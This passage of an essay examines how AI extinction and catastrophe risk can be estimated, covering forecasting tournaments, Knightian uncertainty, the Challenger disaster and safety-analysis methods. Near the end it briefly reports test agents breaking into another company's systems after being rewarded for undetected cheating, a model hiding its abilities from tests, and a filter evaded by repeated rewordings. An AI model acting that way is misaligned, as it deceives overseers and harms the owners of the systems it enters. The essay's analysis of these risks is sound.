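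### Delay also costs lives

Jones's cut-offs rise if AI also reduces death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does. The prospect of saving lives is the strongest reason for accepting more risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number through better medicine, each year of delay would result in about 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented.

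Suppose a government could delay advanced AI by five years. The delay would lead to 150 million deaths, or 1.8% of the people now alive. Counting only those now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8%. If the chance of extinction were below 1.8% to begin with, the delay could not save as many lives as it lost.

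The calculation overstates the benefits of AI, since new medicines take years to test and many deaths have causes other than a lack of scientific knowledge. It also counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill people of every age. If better medicine gave each person it saved another 15 years, and the average person alive had 45 years left, a five-year delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile.

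Counting future generations changes the answer much more. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. Even at Russell's looser limit, the expected loss would be a million future lives a year, compared with 82 among people now alive. Future people would lose only one 200,000th of that period to a five-year delay, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in 200,000.

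Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they hold that a person who is never born loses nothing. Nobody knows how long humanity would last, and advanced AI might also benefit future generations by preventing other disasters, such as pandemics. But leaving future generations out of an assessment is also a position, and the assessor should state it.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Jones's simple calculation assumes that everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year. Real gains would be uneven, though a catastrophe would kill everyone. With log utility, a year of AI use initially reduces expected wellbeing by 0.01 × 6, or 0.06. A person whose consumption grows by 10% gains 0.1 and wants to continue for 40 years, but someone whose consumption grows by only 5% gains 0.05 and would never have agreed to begin.

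Age divides people in a similar way. An 80-year-old with a fatal illness may have little to lose from a gamble that could produce a cure, while a healthy child could lose most of a lifetime. People also differ in how much they dislike risk, and Jones suggests in the slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse. If so, the people who run AI companies may accept a risk near 33% on behalf of others who would refuse anything above 2%.

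Russell told Whitworth that those who want to speed up AI have no right to risk human extinction without everyone's consent. He has also accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). If a cut-off of 2% is acceptable to people who choose the gamble, Starr's factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks would give a cut-off of one in 50,000 for everyone else. Starr was studying ordinary hazards, so the number is only suggestive, but it shows how much consent could matter.

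If everyone had to consent, each of eight billion people would have a veto, and governments could hardly permit any technology with worldwide effects. They would also struggle to justify forbidding a technology if some people would die without it. A more workable standard is that the people who set the limit on risk should be accountable to those who bear the risk.

Companies meet that standard poorly. They keep much of the profit while outsiders bear most of the harm, which is why Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set the thresholds. The companies' behaviour isn't good evidence of how much risk even their own leaders find acceptable. Russell says the chief executives of the main AI companies would like to stop racing but believe that if they did, competitors would overtake them and investors would replace them.

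A national regulator would have more legitimacy, but only within its own country. If the United States allowed a one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction, about 96% of the expected deaths would be among people who can't vote in American elections.

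## Can a probability be trusted when there is no track record?

Hubinger puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%, and Russell wants the chance to be below one in 100 million a year. Comparing those figures makes sense only if the 10% is a meaningful estimate. No AI system has caused an extinction, so nobody can check the estimate against past cases, and researchers disagree about whether governments should use such numbers.

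### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" only for chances that people can calculate or measure. A champagne maker who knows what share of bottles burst can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations with no similar cases to count, such as launching a product unlike any before it, and most of what people call AI risk is uncertainty in this sense.

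Bayesians reply that any belief can be given a probability, because people's bets show how confident they are. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that these degrees of belief must follow the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain and a 60% chance that it won't. They will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, and so lose 20p whatever the weather.

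The rules make beliefs consistent but not accurate. A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. For example, one urn might hold 50 red and 50 black balls, and another 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A sensible person would put the chance of drawing red at 50% for both. After drawing ten reds in a row from each urn, replacing the ball each time, that person would still say 50% for the first but about 92% for the second. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI resemble the initial 50% for the second urn in that little evidence is behind them, but nobody can run repeated trials to improve them.

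### The case against extinction estimates

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the best-known case against using these estimates. They reissued the essay in 2026, as estimates like Hubinger's were spreading, and said the new numbers were no more rigorous than the old ones. They accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must justify this to the public, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways.

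One way to estimate a probability without a track record is to count how often similar events have happened. Statisticians call the set of similar events a reference class. A car insurer can choose between several reasonable classes of driver, and the choice might change its estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, the choice can change the estimate far more. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a risk of about one in a million a year. But Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, which suggests that meeting a more capable species is far more dangerous. Neither class closely matches the case of AI, because no species in either one built its own rival.

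Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a tested model. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they do. Nobody has a similar model of technical progress, governance and the control of superhuman AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster without a reference class or a model is reporting "feelings dressed up as numbers".

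A forecaster's good record may not show that their probabilities for rare disasters are accurate. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen, their scores on that question differ by only 0.0001. Luck on everyday questions can easily change a forecaster's score by more than that.

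Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that if questions are spread evenly from impossible to certain, it would take about a trillion of them to reliably identify the better forecaster by Brier score. The number is so large because only one question in 100 concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A test made up entirely of rare events would take far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and none happens, the rule of three suggests that the forecasts were too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody could detect such a bias is therefore too strong. But passing such a test wouldn't show that someone's extinction forecasts can be trusted, because a person who is good at forecasting dam failures may know nothing about superhuman AI.

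They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

### Can anyone avoid a probability?

Critics of this argument point out that a government has to do something, and that doing nothing is also a choice. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that every decision involves an implicit forecast. For example, suppose a law would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The law is worth its cost if

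0.5 × p × $10 trillion > $10 billion, so p > 0.2%

A minister who rejects the law because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below one in 500. Refusing to state a probability only hides that judgement. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress.

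The calculation also helps Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because the minister only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.2%. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is hard to defend, because it would rule out fire insurance, which is sensible to buy when you don't know whether your house will burn down, even though it would be a waste of money if you were certain it wouldn't.

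One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the uncertainty applies to their own position too. They say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction *more* likely, and that forecast has no track record either. The dispute then depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI, while Russell places it on the companies that build it. Better forecasting can't settle that question, because it is about what people owe each other when nobody knows how large the risk is.

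### What forecasters have produced

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some participants were experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on short-term questions. The organisers paid them for accuracy and for persuading each other.

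The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds after months of argument.

The institute later recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to work out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Many of their disagreements came from general views about how the world works, which facts about AI were unlikely to change.

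By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, but both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the results AI models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
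|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the three results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 17 to one. But the same progress in language models produced all three, so the evidence is closer to what a single question would give, which is two or three to one. The evidence is also about what AI can do, and someone could expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep AI under control.

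The institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It has also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which four leading AI models research and estimate the same kinds of risk. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both by the institute, give these median estimates for a catastrophe from AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

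| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. There is some reason to trust these models on ordinary questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, and in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

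That record covers questions that resolve within months, while almost all the estimated danger comes later. AIRO puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 12 months at 0.01%. To reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the risk would have to average about 0.14% a year after the first 12 months, 14 times the first year's risk. Checking the first year's forecast would therefore reveal little about the accuracy of the later ones. The models also search the web before they answer, so they may find the human panels' estimates and stay close to them. If so, agreement between AIRO and the experts would be weaker evidence than it looks.

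Good forecasters also keep failing to predict AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* offers two explanations. The failures may all share one cause, in which case forecasters were unlucky once rather than many times. Or their usual method of starting from how often similar things have happened and then adjusting a little may work badly for AI. Policymakers would also need conditional forecasts, such as how much a particular law would reduce the risk, and AI models did significantly worse on those when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

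The definition of a catastrophe can matter more than the choice of forecaster. A panel of 272 experts assembled by MIT researchers judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The panel counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophes. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these estimates imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Both panels could be right only if the 18 risks overlapped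 heavily or much of the expected harm was to democracy and privacy.

### Learning from smaller disasters

AIRO also forecasts smaller disasters, down to about a thousand deaths, which people may observe. The economist Tim Harford thinks this could reveal something about the larger risks. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) likewise recommends comparing a model's predictions about small, common disasters with what happens. A model that predicts ten such disasters in a decade is almost certainly wrong if there are none.

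Passing this test is much weaker evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that AI accidents killing at least 100 people happen once a year. If accidents ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, one that kills at least 800 million people will happen about once in eight million years. If they are a third as common, it will happen about once in 2,000 years. After ten years, assessors would expect about one accident with at least 1,000 deaths under the first assumption and about three under the second, and chance could easily account for that difference.

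Both calculations assume that large disasters are bigger versions of small ones. That is true of asteroids, but an AI that seized power might do so through abilities that today's models lack. titotal makes this point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, using the example of deaths from AI so far, which are few and would suggest a very low chance of extinction. Small disasters can also change the risk of large ones. Some of the institute's forecasters expected early accidents to lead governments to impose protections, which could make a large disaster less likely.

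### When the argument itself may be wrong

An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has assumed that the calculation is right. Ord and colleagues separate the two questions. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the expert's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, that there is a one-in-1,000 chance the argument is flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if it is. The full calculation is

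0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that mistakes can kill patients.

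An argument can fail because of an error in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. In 1954 American bomb designers expected a test explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* offers the wartime calculation that a bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere as an example for AI researchers. That calculation is a good example of taking a frightening idea seriously and testing it, but the 1954 explosion shows that weapons physicists could also get an important calculation wrong.

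Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from an American collider below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, and nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Two researchers pointed this out and corrected the analysis after the collider had run for five years, and the estimated risk was still tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. In the formula, a figure that small adds almost nothing to the total risk compared with any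 realistic chance that the reasoning is wrong.

When a probability has no track record, the best remedy is to support it with independent arguments. Like backup software, a second argument helps much less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Independent arguments are hard to find for AI. For example, two tests of the same model may both assume that it isn't hiding its abilities, and both fail if it is.

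The formula can also lower an estimate. If an argument puts the chance of extinction at 10%, but has an even chance of being wrong, in which case the true figure is 1%, the combined estimate is 5.5%. Doubt about an argument changes a high estimate by a modest factor, but it can raise a tiny one a thousandfold. Claims that AI is extremely safe therefore need much stronger support than claims that it is fairly dangerous.

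### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch and killed its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 flights, while its managers put it at one in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

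*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22% on the engineers' estimate and one in 4,000 on the managers'. The accident was therefore almost 900 times as likely if the engineers were right. Even someone who had been 99% sure that the managers were right should then have thought the engineers about nine times as likely to be right. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

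The engineers based their figure partly on judgement, but they also had a rough reference class. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about one in 24. He thought one in 50 was fairer for mature rockets and that special care might lower the rate to about one in 100. The managers argued that the chance of success was necessarily close to 100% because the shuttle carried people. Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 100% or that it ought to be.

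*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares *Challenger* with AI and argues that the evidence for the two differs only in degree, because the shuttle engineers had no large trials either. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands precise statistics before acting. But the degree matters, because the shuttle's risk could be estimated from about 2,900 earlier rocket flights and there is no such record for superhuman AI.

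### What makes AI harder to estimate

An AI model's abilities can change within months, unlike a shuttle's design, which changes little between flights. In AIRO's models, the estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by 42% under the assumption that AI would improve faster than expected over six months. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose frontier models.

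People also adapt to safeguards, a problem that doesn't arise when estimating the chance that a valve or rocket will fail. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers respond by banning accounts and improving the filter, so the 99% soon stops being accurate. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that such responses make it unclear what an extinction estimate includes. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, then ask how much a mission to deflect it would help. It's hard to separate the risk from the safeguards in this way for AI, because making a model more controllable is part of making it useful, and companies would do some of that work anyway.

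Tests can overstate or understate the danger of an AI model. An article in Breakthrough Journal argues that the most alarming incidents, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems, happened in experiments meant to push models to their limits, with the usual safeguards switched off. Such a test may exaggerate the danger from the released product. But the article also explains that training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating. A model that has learned to cheat this way could also do well on a safety test without being safe.

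Finally, some harms won't be on anyone's list. Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" includes them in the calculation but doesn't describe them. Harford tells of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate and still not have helped, because the company hadn't considered that the computing would happen on laptops and game consoles.

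### Deciding without a precise probability

An assessor can report a range instead of a single figure. The two groups in the institute's collaboration would give 0.12% to 20%. A $10 billion law that pays for itself above 0.2% is worthwhile almost everywhere in that range. A $100 billion law would pay for itself only above 2%, and the groups would disagree about it. The main weakness of a range is that someone still has to decide which part to act on. Averaging the two figures gives about 10%, while their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1.5%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when estimates differ this much, and prefers to show the whole spread. But a government that wants to minimise expected harm, and thinks the groups equally likely to be right, should use 10%.

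Engineers often rely on safety margins. If a bridge has to carry 100 tonnes, they design it to carry 300, which protects against errors they haven't identified. A margin works only if engineers know what to measure and how failure depends on it. Before *Challenger*, hot gas had burned a third of the way through some rubber seals in the rocket joints, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the seals to burn at all, so the damage showed there was no margin. Google's alert thresholds are a margin for AI, but they could fail if a new model passed the alert level and the critical level at once.

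The precautionary principle applies when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, they agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective protection. This is sensible but vague, because it leaves open how much to spend and how plausible the threat must be. A stricter version would ban a technology until its developers prove it safe. But a ban can also cause irreversible harm, for example if people die of diseases that AI would have cured, so the stricter version could forbid both the technology and the ban. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the worse a threat would be, the less probable it needs to be for people to take it seriously, and considers whether this would let any sufficiently terrible story block anything. It replies that the estimated probabilities for AI are far from tiny,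 which answers the objection only for people who accept those estimates.

Fixed prohibitions avoid the calculation. A government need not estimate how likely an AI system is to make a mistake before forbidding it to launch nuclear weapons, and inspectors would have a definite rule to enforce. But a prohibition covers only what its drafters thought of, and it can outlast the reasons for it. Broad prohibitions also run into exceptions, even when they sound uncontroversial. Breakthrough Journal points out that armies are already building AI weapons to kill people, which a rule that AI must never kill people would forbid.

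Other methods assume that a disaster happens, without estimating its probability. Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard carried out a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that a terrorist attack using AI had already happened and asked how. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper predicts that the attacker would probably use a poorly protected commercial model or one that anybody can download. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. These methods can reveal weak points and likely costs, but they don't show how much is worth spending to prevent one disaster rather than another.

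Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for finding failures of control instead of broken parts. In her system-theoretic analysis, an assessor lists the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who controls what and the information they receive. For each action, the assessor then asks whether it could be unsafe to omit it, take it in the wrong circumstances, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon.

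For Chatbot B, whose faulty update could kill 10,000 people, one such action is when the pharmacists approve an update. Approval is unsafe if their list of test questions doesn't cover the affected drug, so the assessor would ask where the list came from and find that the automatic checks use the same one. Another such action is withdrawing a faulty update, which comes too late if the developer learns about wrong doses only from hospitals. The method suits AI because it can find ways an accident could happen even when every part works as its designers intended. Its main weakness is that it doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, so an assessor could list 200 ways the chatbot could kill someone without being able to tell which ten to fix first.
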